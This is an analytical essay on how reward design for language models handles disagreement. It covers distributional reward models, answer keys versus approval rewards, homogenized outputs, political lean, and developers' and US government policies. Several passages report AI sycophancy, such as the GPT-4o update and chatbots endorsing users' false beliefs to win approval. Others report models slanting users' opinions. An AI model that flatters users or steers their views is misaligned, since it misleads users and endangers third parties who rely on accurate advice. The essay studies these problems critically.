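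Using a language model as the judge instead of a reward model, as StepFun does for prompts whose answers can't be checked, doesn't seem to help. With a widely used judging prompt, a judge picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which raters diverged and 73.1 percent of those on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also compared a judge's scores for two reasonable responses to ambiguous requests. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. A designer who used these scores as rewards would train the model to ask less often, without having decided that asking is worse.

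### Rewards that record disagreement

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a *distributional reward model*, which predicts a range of opinion for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the model predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, which give a bell curve for the difference in reward between two answers. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training then fits the predicted share for each category to the raters' actual votes.

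To see what the variance adds, suppose answer A's mean reward is 0.4 above answer B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, nearly everyone calls the pair a tie or slightly prefers A. If the standard deviation is 2, about 29 percent strongly prefer A and 17 percent strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model could give a gap of 0.4 in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether distributional reward models could identify the pairs that divided raters. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair above a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The best distributional models reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, a gain of about 0.16 over comparable ordinary models. The version with means and variances also predicted which answer a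 rater would choose as well as ordinary models did.

A score of 0.65 still means the detector ranks the two pairs the wrong way round about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest using it to remove divisive examples from training or to treat them differently, but they did not train a language model this way. A designer who records the disagreement must also decide how to use it. If the designer trains on the mean reward and ignores the variance, training favors the more popular answer as before.

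### When raters accept several answers

Forcing raters to choose between two answers hides any agreement that both are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that constraint in *Hidden Consensus*. They drew topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, wrote prompts about them, and had three language models answer each prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants then marked answers as acceptable or not, with three participants assigned to each prompt.

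On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two of the three answers won majority support. A scoring rule that keeps only the top answer would discard the other majority-supported answers. One prompt was about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three raters accepted an answer that gave pragmatic corporate advice, and two of them also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and workplace custom.

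The 79 percent figure is close to what chance alone would produce. Participants marked answers acceptable in 625 of 963 ratings, or about 65 percent. If every rating were an independent draw at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have two or more majority-supported answers. If all three raters must accept an answer, 23 prompts, or 21.5 percent, have more than one such answer, compared with about 18 percent expected by chance. The experiment shows that people often accept several answers when the format allows it. It offers much less support for the idea that each accepted answer represents a distinct cultural outlook, particularly since Chua and colleagues note that the three models sometimes converged on the same cautious position.

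Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a close runner-up keeps a high score, and how rare it becomes depends on β. On 44 of the prompts, two or more answers tied for first place, and a reward that reflected the tie would favor none of them over the others. Chua and colleagues describe answers being discarded outright, which happens when a designer turns the ratings into a single target answer, as in an answer key. They warn that their sample is too small to show how common the pattern is in Malaysia as a whole.

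An answer key can go wrong even when no values are in dispute. If asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both dates are correct, and the question doesn't specify which event the user means. Rewarding only 1957 trains the model to leave out the date that people in Sabah and Sarawak may have in mind. A good answer would give both dates and explain them.

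As an example of a real conflict of values, Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a polling organization. Nationally, 49 percent supported the existing privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups, and 48 percent favored equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73 percent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia favored equal treatment.

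If raters voted as the survey respondents answered, the outcome of training would depend on whom the designer recruited. If every rater took a side and the model started evenly balanced, then at β = 5 a national pool would leave it supporting the privileges in about 53 percent of its answers. A pool of young Malays would raise that to 99 percent, as much as an answer key would, and an East Malaysian pool would lower it to about 4 percent. Smaller choices about whom to count can also matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that dropping raters who answered inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

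### Sameness in open-ended answers

If rewards reduce variety, models should repeat themselves on requests that have many good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from logs of real chatbot use. More than half were requests for creative writing. They gave 100 of the queries to more than 70 models and asked each model for 50 answers per query. They then measured how similar the answers were in meaning by comparing their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

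Different models also gave similar answers. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly called it a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much of this is a real loss of variety. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which are hardly similar. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8, because both answers addressed the same request in a similar tone. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above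 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

Nobody in this dispute has a good set of human answers to compare with the models'. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of those they received.

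They do confirm a strong concentration on one idea. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the metaphors for time they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of those from 43 of the original models. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the answers they could classify, but that fell to about 35 percent when the prompt told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more of the answers couldn't be classified. This fits the formula for training, which makes unpopular answers rare without removing them. A user who wants a less common metaphor can often get one by asking, so this loss of variety is relatively easy to repair.

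Jiang and colleagues' experiment does not show that rewards cause the sameness. They leave causal analysis to others and mention shared training data, text generated by other models, and alignment training as possible explanations. A test of the cause would compare the same model before and after preference training, and ideally after training with several different rewards.

Jiang and colleagues' work with human raters bears more directly on rewards, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not challenge it. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. The reward models tracked the average human rating less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed strongly about an answer. Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. If 25 people consider two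 poems equally good on average but the reward model scores one higher, training favors that poem even though the raters had no overall preference for it.

Part of that drop in correlation may be a statistical artifact, though. When answers in a group have similar average ratings, even a good predictor will correlate less with those ratings because they vary so little. The groups with the most disagreement were also small. For the scores on single answers, they contained 2 to 16 percent of the 750 answers, or 15 to 120. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reward models separate answers on which people are divided, but it doesn't show how much variety a model loses when a developer trains it on those scores.

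### Political leanings

A reward can also favor one side of a political question even when nobody has written an answer key for the question or asked raters about it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. The training data covered common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science and simple everyday facts, and the team removed the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

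The experiment used three sizes of model and four datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received a higher average reward, and the difference usually grew with model size. It was clearest on climate, energy and labor unions, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher. Three publicly available reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, also favored the left-leaning statements.

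Fulay and colleagues could not explain this. They trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words, to test whether the cause might be wording that happens to be common in both true and left-leaning statements. The simple model showed a similar pattern on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets.

Some of the lean may not be an error. Two statements about climate can disagree about what is happening to the planet as well as what governments should do, and a reward for truth should favor the accurate description. A designer who forced every pair to score equally would treat the factual disagreement as a matter of taste. Whether unions deserve more power depends much more on values, so a lean there is harder to defend as accuracy. Fulay and colleagues' averages don't separate these two kinds of lean. Another language model wrote the statements, which may have introduced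 other biases, and the largest reward model they trained had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

No one seems to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the truthfulness result, but later work suggests where the lean might come from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different language models differ in their values, even when the preference data are the same. Fulay and colleagues built all of their truth-trained reward models on one family, Pythia, so the lean could partly predate the truthfulness training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training datasets it examined. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models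 (r = 0.88), though eight issues is a small sample and a correlation doesn't establish the cause.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the bias comes from the goals developers set in training, such as avoiding harm, because these rest on norms that overlap with left-leaning principles. If so, a designer who rewards harmlessness is already taking a position on some evaluative questions. The argument seems to fit reward models trained on ordinary preferences better than those that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts about science and Wikipedia entries.

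Tests of finished chatbots also find a left lean, but the results are less stable. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a popular voting-advice questionnaire to compare models' positions with those of German parties. The models, especially the larger ones, tended toward left-leaning parties, but their positions also changed with the language of the questions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analyzed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measured bias often shifted with the wording of the prompt. Models tuned to follow instructions still generally leaned further left than those without such tuning. Later stages of training may therefore contribute to the lean, but this comparison doesn't show that the reward is responsible.

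A slant of this kind leaves some users' views poorly represented even if it changes nobody's mind. A person who asks for the best case for their own view and gets a weak one has received worse help than someone whose view the model favors. Measuring rewards can't show whether the slant also changes people's opinions. That requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to talk to either a slanted model or a balanced one.

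The sycophancy experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Naveed and Fain are only indirect evidence here, because both varied how much the model agreed with the user. A model that flatters everyone pushes people on the left and right in opposite directions, so its effects on overall opinion could partly cancel. If the model instead has a fixed slant, it pushes both groups the same way, and even a small effect on each person could shift the overall balance of opinion.

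## Which error costs more

Nobody has measured the two errors on a common scale, so anyone comparing them has to consider separate factors. Five seem to matter most: how much harm an error does and to whom, how it grows with optimization pressure, how easy it is to notice, how easy it is to undo, and whether it pushes all users the same way.

The harm from a wrong answer to a factual question depends on what the user does with it. A user who keeps believing that muscle turns into fat suffers very little harm. But if a chatbot wrongly confirms a contractor's hope that a wall is safe to remove, and the contractor removes it, the people living upstairs are in danger. Imposing one answer to an evaluative question usually harms each user less, because the favored answer isn't wrong, but it can still harm one person a lot. If one treatment offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one,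 a model that always recommends the longer life will steer some patients into a treatment that doesn't fit what they care about.

More optimization pressure amplifies the effect of equal reward gaps equally, whichever error produced them. But on factual questions an approval reward often favors the correct answer, as it did on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and there more pressure should usually improve accuracy. Suppose 35 percent of prompts have a reward gap of 1 in favor of a false belief, the rest have the same gap in favor of the correction, and the model starts out endorsing the belief 20 percent of the time. Averaged over all prompts, it endorses false beliefs 19 percent of the time at β = 0.5, 20 percent at β = 1, 25 percent at β = 2 and 33 percent at β = 4. At β = 1 the average is the same as before training, although the model has become twice as likely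 to endorse the false belief on the 35 percent of prompts where the reward favors it. With an answer key for evaluative questions, no share of prompts improves to offset the damage, because every increase in β makes the other defensible answers rarer on every question that has a key.

Imposing one answer is easier for a developer to detect, because the test doesn't require a correct answer. A tester can ask the necklace question 20 times and count the answers. A model that splits evenly between gold and silver would say gold at least 19 times in only about one in 50,000 tests, while a model trained on the answer key at β = 5 would do so almost every time. Counting answers wouldn't show whether a model is wrong about a security flaw in a large program. But a user who sees a single confident recommendation of gold can't tell whether the model gives it in half of its conversations or in nearly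 all of them.

In either case, a developer can withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, but can't undo what people have come to believe in the meantime or what they have done, such as taking down a wall. Bad factual advice often comes to light eventually, for instance when the ceiling cracks. But people who have drifted toward a developer's view of labor unions get no such sign, and they may never ask for a correction.

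Finally, the harm depends on whether errors are correlated across users. Imagine a million voters, split 505,000 to 495,000. A sycophantic chatbot that tells all of them they are right changes no votes. A chatbot with a fixed slant that wins over one in a hundred voters on the larger side, and none on the other, moves 5,050 votes and reverses the result. But opposite errors cancel only when the harm lies in a total, such as an election result. If one patient is wrongly told to take too much of a drug and another too little, both can be harmed. Sycophantic errors also stop canceling when most users share a misconception.

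### When the ratings rise and the accuracy falls

Treating a factual task as a matter of taste may be the worse error, mainly because the designer's usual measure, rater approval, hides it. If raters prefer a pleasing wrong answer, approval rises as accuracy falls, and the model seems to the developer to be improving. The real examples fit this only loosely, since Naveed and Fain's users were rating conversations about policy and emails, and the problem with the GPT-4o update was mostly flattery.

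Approval ratings also leave out everyone who didn't take part in the conversation. Suppose the advice about the wall benefits the contractor by 1, which pleases him, and harms the people upstairs by 100. An approval reward includes the benefit but not the harm, and a million more ratings from contractors would only make the estimate of the benefit more precise. Such cases are common in medicine and engineering, because the person asking is often a nurse, a parent or a builder, and someone else bears the risk.

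The best reply is that the fault in an answer key is just as hard to see. If the key lists gold as the correct answer to the necklace question, measured accuracy rises as the model stops answering silver, and this also looks like learning. Developers also have large sets of questions with known answers, and can use them to detect a gap between approval and accuracy. In regulated fields, a pharmacist or building inspector can catch bad advice before it injures someone.

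This reply weakens the argument about concealment more than the argument about harm. Question sets with known answers don't cover facts that nobody has checked, and an inspector who asks the same chatbot offers little protection. When the stakes are high and answers are hard to verify, treating factual questions as matters of taste still looks like the more dangerous error.

### False balance in climate reporting

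Journalists have made a similar mistake. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 articles on global warming from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. Another 35 percent covered both views but stressed the human contribution. The rest were split about evenly between articles that presented only the human contribution and articles that stressed doubts about it.

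These reporters were following a professional norm of fairness, not necessarily trying to please anyone. That norm works well for a dispute over taxes but badly for a question about the atmosphere. Readers learned that people disagreed, but not how strong the evidence was on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that presenting comments from both sides can mislead even well-informed readers. People who saw exact counts of how many experts took each position perceived less consensus if they also read a comment from each side.

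The practice did fade. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, examined 4,856 newspaper articles from five countries, published between 2005 and 2019, and judged about 90 percent of them accurate on the human contribution. So the error could be detected and reversed, but only over many years, and only because researchers could compare the articles with a scientific consensus. Whatever harm the delay caused falls largely on people who never read those newspapers. Nobody knows how large that harm is, because companies and campaigners were also lobbying against climate policy and no study has isolated the effect of balanced reporting.

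The 2004 result also needs a qualification, because equal attention was a smaller mistake in 1989 than in 2002. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, didn't expect unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect for a decade or more. By 2001, it considered most of the recent warming likely to be due to greenhouse gases.

### One view for everyone

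The first argument that imposing one answer is the worse error concerns scale. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, says that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic wants to avoid a "homogenization of views." A newspaper with a strong editorial line also reaches many people, but its readers usually know the line and can buy another paper. People whose view was marked wrong in an answer key may not know that the key existed.

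They also had no say in it. A developer could ask them. Anthropic once tried this by collecting principles from the public, keeping those that passed a threshold of consensus within both of two opinion groups, and training a model on the result. The public's list shared roughly half of its concepts and values with the company's, so it matters who writes the rules. The method can produce rules that most people accept, but the consensus threshold removes whatever the groups disagree about, so it doesn't settle what a model should do on the questions that divide them.

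An imposed answer may also reinforce itself from one model to the next. Suppose a model starts evenly split between gold and silver, and an answer key at β = 1 moves it to 73 percent gold. If a third of the next model's training text comes from this one and the rest is human writing that stays evenly split, the next model starts at about 58 percent gold, and the same key moves it to 79 percent. The one after that reaches 80 percent, and the drift nearly stops there because most of the training text is still evenly split. It would go much further only if human writers also came to favor gold.

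In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a model that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a survey afterwards had shifted toward it. The study shows an immediate effect on one topic, but not whether the effect lasts or survives contact with other sources.

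Defenders of a single default can reply that anyone who wants the case for silver can ask for it, and that people who dislike one company's model can use another's. This is a good defense for necklaces, but it is less convincing for politics, where users may not know what is missing and another company's model may give a similar answer.

The feedback argument depends on several steps that nobody has measured together. The problems of scale and of having no say arise as soon as a company releases the model.

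### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods about the virus that it would remove. On May 26, it stopped removing the claim, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. President Biden announced the same day that he had given US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question.

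The February list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, which researchers had tested in large studies and rejected. Facebook applied the same rule to this claim and the one about the virus's origin, although the evidence against the vaccine claim was far stronger. In May it removed only the origin claim from the list.

This question was factual, unlike the choice between gold and silver. Either people made the virus or they didn't, and the evidence available in early 2021 didn't settle it. Facebook's mistake was to enforce an answer to a hard-to-verify question before anyone could establish a reliable one. That answer may have been right. When the intelligence agencies reported in August 2021, they were divided over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but most judged, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it. When confidence is that low, it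 is better to state a probability than to delete the opposing view.

Much of the argument about imposing one answer still applies. One company's decision applied to all of its users at once, and those it overruled had no vote. Facebook reversed the decision fairly quickly because scientists and journalists could keep arguing elsewhere and because new investigations gave it a reason to reconsider. There would be no such investigations on a question of values, so an imposed answer could plausibly last much longer.

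### How developers and the US government weigh the errors

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't foresee, while a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to point out information and consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user.

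OpenAI doesn't rank the two dangers there, but it treats style and objectivity differently. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed guidance on style because it believes style should follow each user's preferences, language and culture, but it kept a firmer default of answering objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the person wants to hear it. This rules out sycophancy but still lets a user request a one-sided essay. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases, which would include most contested questions.

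A written rule also has no effect until the model is trained to follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the GPT-4o update was excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's specification prohibited this. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the specification.

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026 and says it uses the document at various stages of training, including to generate training data. On factual questions, the company wants Claude to have calibrated confidence, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It considers deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty. On political issues such as abortion, it wants Claude to keep its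 opinions to itself by default and to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support.

The constitution comes closer to ranking the two errors than OpenAI's passage does, because it is stricter about deceptive falsehoods than about slant. Businesses that build on Claude can switch off balanced perspectives, for example to create a debate-practice tool, but they can't have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule.

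One of Anthropic's rules, however, blurs the line between fact and value. Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. This guards against imposing one answer to a moral question. But if the evidence on an empirical question favors one side four to one, Claude would repeat the newspapers' mistake by presenting several perspectives as equals, unless it also follows the rule on calibration and gives the odds. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics isn't fully neutral. An article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* adds that the sources of the company's more specific guidelines are unclear, so outsiders have a harder time telling whose judgments they contain.

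The US government's purchasing rules guard against both errors. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the White House budget office, restates them. "Truth-seeking" means that models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers don't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

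Because the ban includes the word "intentionally", it wouldn't obviously cover an unintended slant like the one in Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained reward models, although the same principle also calls for neutral, nonpartisan tools. The exception for visible judgments reflects the same concern as the complaint about hidden answer keys, since users can more easily discount a view if they know it is there.

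Vought doesn't explain how to decide which principle governs a contested question. He does note that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, so the weight of each principle can depend on the use. Agencies may ask vendors how a model responds when information is contradictory or open to individual interpretation, and may ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that biases answers and makes them less accurate. Here the government decides which commitments count as ideology, and that decision is also partly evaluative.

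The guidance covers models that federal agencies buy, except for national security systems, and doesn't regulate what companies offer the public. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) set out both principles in a letter on acquisitions that May. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the guidance as in force until December 11, 2027, unless the budget director extends it.

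### Where the balance tips

Which error is worse depends on the domain. Treating a factual question as a matter of taste tends to do more harm where a single wrong answer can injure someone and the user can't check it. Imposing one answer on an evaluative question tends to do more harm where the same people lose out repeatedly and no later event would reveal the mistake. The table applies this to particular domains. Researchers have measured parts of the mechanism in some of them, but every verdict on which error does more harm is a judgment.

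| Domain | Error that plausibly costs more | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses and interactions | Treating fact as taste | One wrong answer can cause serious injury | Judgment |
| Safety of buildings and software | Treating fact as taste | Third parties bear the harm, and checking is slow | Judgment |
| Common misconceptions | Treating fact as taste, usually at low cost | Raters may share the misconception | Shapira and colleagues measured the reward tilt; the cost is a judgment |
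| Established science that is politically disputed | Treating fact as taste | False balance hides the strength of the evidence | Boykoff and Boykoff measured the coverage; the cost is a judgment |
| Unresolved facts, such as the origin of a virus | Neither clearly; an early answer key and an approval reward both distort the odds | The evidence supports only a probability | Judgment, informed by the Facebook case |
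| Choice between medical treatments with different benefits | Imposing one answer, once the patient has accurate facts | Patients weigh length and comfort of life differently | Judgment |
| Political and religious values | Imposing one answer | The same groups lose repeatedly, and all users feel the same push | Fulay and colleagues measured a lean in rewards; the cost is a judgment |
| Poems, gifts and writing style | Imposing one answer, at low cost | Variety shrinks, but users can ask for something else | Schaeffer and colleagues measured the concentration of ideas; the cost is a judgment |

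## From costs to a standard of evidence

A designer who thinks that one of the two errors is four times as bad as the other, for a certain kind of task, can work out from that ratio how sure to be before treating such a task as evaluative. Let T be the cost of treating a factual task as a matter of taste, and I the cost of imposing one answer on an evaluative task. Correct choices cost nothing. If q is the probability that the task has no right answer, then

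expected cost of treating the task as evaluative = (1 − q) × T

expected cost of treating the task as factual = q × I

Treating the task as evaluative is cheaper when (1 − q) × T is less than q × I, which rearranges to

q > T / (T + I)

The right-hand side is the *evidential threshold*, which is 0.8 when T = 4 and I = 1. If the designer puts q at 0.7, treating the task as evaluative has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and treating it as factual has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The designer should therefore treat it as factual, even though it probably isn't. When T = 1 and I = 3, the threshold is 0.25, so a 30 percent chance that the task has no right answer is enough to treat it as evaluative.

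The rule comes from cost-sensitive classification, the part of machine learning that deals with classifying things when some mistakes are worse than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same threshold and apply it to cases such as cancer diagnosis, where missing a tumor is much worse than a false alarm. Multiplying T and I by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so the designer needs only their ratio.

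The correct choice can itself be expensive, such as checking a large program for security flaws. Ling and Sheng show that the decision stays the same if one subtracts the cost of the correct choice from the cost of the mistake, so the correct choice can be treated as costing nothing. T is therefore the extra cost of the wrong reward over the right one. If approval-trained answers about the program would do 6 units of harm and a reliable answer key costs 2 units to build, T is 4. If the key cost 7, T would be negative, and the designer should use an approval reward even for a question that is certainly factual. This may be true of many trivial facts.

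Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A designer would make this mistake by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, but a one-sided chatbot with a balanced one. Compared with no chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot would seem harmless, since it slightly improved accuracy.

### Updating on disagreement

To use the threshold, the designer needs an estimate of q. Suppose that informed people disagree about a task, and that such disagreement occurs in 90 percent of evaluative tasks and 40 percent of hard factual ones. (All the rates in this example are hypothetical.) The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the task is evaluative than if it is factual. Here it is 90/40, or 2.25. Bayes' rule then gives

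odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the task was equally likely to be evaluative or hard factual, the disagreement raises the odds that it is evaluative to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. Of 100 evaluative tasks and 100 hard factual ones, 90 evaluative and 40 factual tasks show disagreement, so 69 percent of the 130 tasks with disagreement are evaluative. When T = 4 and I = 1, the probability must reach 0.8, so the designer should go on treating the task as factual.

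Suppose the designer also notices that people defend their answers by citing what they want or value, and that this happens in 80 percent of evaluative tasks and 20 percent of hard factual ones. This observation has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two observations are independent within each kind of task, their ratios multiply to 9, and the probability rises to 0.90, which passes the threshold.

Agreement would have been stronger evidence than disagreement in this example. It occurs in 10 percent of the evaluative tasks and 60 percent of the factual ones, a ratio of 1 to 6, so it would have lowered the probability that the task is evaluative from 0.5 to 0.14.

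The starting point matters as much as the observations. If the prompt comes from a pool of questions about drug doses, of which the designer thinks only one in five is evaluative, the odds start at 1 to 4. The same two observations then raise them to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69, and the task stays on the factual side. Since the final odds must exceed T/I, the evidence that the designer needs is

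combined likelihood ratio > (T / I) / starting odds

For T/I = 4, this is 4 from even odds and 16 from a starting probability of 0.2. Elkan proves a general formula for converting a probability from one pool to another, assuming that only the proportions of the two kinds of task differ. A task that scores 0.69 based on disagreement alone in an evenly mixed pool would score 0.36 in the pool of drug questions. A developer who tunes a task sorter on chat logs and then runs it on medical prompts without this correction will send too many of those prompts to the preference judge.

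### When two observations overlap

Multiplying 2.25 by 4 is correct only if, within each kind of task, people who disagree are no more likely to cite their values than people who agree. That is doubtful for factual questions, because people seldom bring their values into one until they are arguing about it.

Suppose, then, that out of 100 factual tasks, people disagree on 40 and cite values on 20, and that those 20 are all among the 40. The rate of each observation on its own is unchanged. But among tasks where people disagree, they now cite values on 80 percent of the evaluative ones and 50 percent of the factual ones, so the second observation has a ratio of only 1.6. The combined ratio is 3.6, and the probability that the task is evaluative is 0.78, just below the threshold.

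| | Evaluative tasks showing both, of 100 | Factual tasks showing both, of 100 | Probability that a task showing both is evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations independent | 72 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Observations overlap in factual tasks | 72 | 20 | 0.78 |

Whether the observations are independent or overlap can determine whether using them lowers the total cost or raises it. With 1,000 tasks, half of each kind, T = 4 and I = 1, treating every task as factual costs 500. Suppose the designer instead treats a task as evaluative whenever it shows both observations. If the observations are independent, 40 factual tasks and 140 evaluative ones get the wrong reward, and the total cost falls to 300. If they overlap, 100 factual tasks and 140 evaluative ones get the wrong reward, and the total rises to 540, so the designer would have done better to collect no evidence.

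Counting the same observation more than once has a more extreme effect. If five language models disagree with a sixth, and the designer counts each as a separate observation with a ratio of 2.25, the probability comes out at 0.98. If the five were trained on much the same text and always answer alike, it should still be 0.69. Elkan describes this fault in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every feature as independent and usually produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They still tend to rank cases in the right order, so Elkan suggests finding the cutoff by trial on labeled examples instead of taking it from the formula. A designer can do this only with tasks already known to be factual or evaluative.

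### Costs set the threshold and leave the belief alone

Neither T nor I appears in the updating. Learning that a wrong answer about a wall could kill someone gives a designer a reason to ask for more evidence before rewarding approval, but it isn't evidence that the question has an answer. A designer who lowers the probability because the stakes are high, and then also applies the high threshold, counts the stakes twice. Dividing the odds by 4 out of caution and then requiring odds of 4 to 1 is the same as requiring original odds of 16 to 1, a probability threshold of 0.94.

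This mistake is hard to spot from outside because, as Ling and Sheng note, costs and starting odds are interchangeable in the final decision. In the example, disagreement alone gives odds of 2.25, which is too low when T/I is 4. A designer who wants the other result can get it by either doubling the starting odds or halving T. A reviewer would need different arguments to challenge each change, because doubling the odds is a claim about the kind of task and halving T is a claim about how much harm an error does.

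Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over whether anyone can separate factual judgments from evaluative ones. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses and, because evidence never proves a hypothesis, must decide when it is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold formula quantifies how the required certainty depends on the seriousness of a mistake.

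Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet to monkeys, and the evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe would then be wrong for one of them, so the scientist should report the probability that it is free of live virus and let each decide whether to use it.

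Jeffrey's advice suits a team that labels tasks for several products. If the team marks a task as "evaluative", it applies one cost ratio on behalf of everyone who later uses the label. If it records 0.69, the designer of a medical assistant with T/I = 4 can treat the task as factual, and the designer of a writing tool with T/I = 1/3 can treat it as evaluative. But a training run needs an actual reward, and whoever picks it is in the position that Rudner described. (Mixing the two rewards is also a choice, and how to mix them depends on T and I.)

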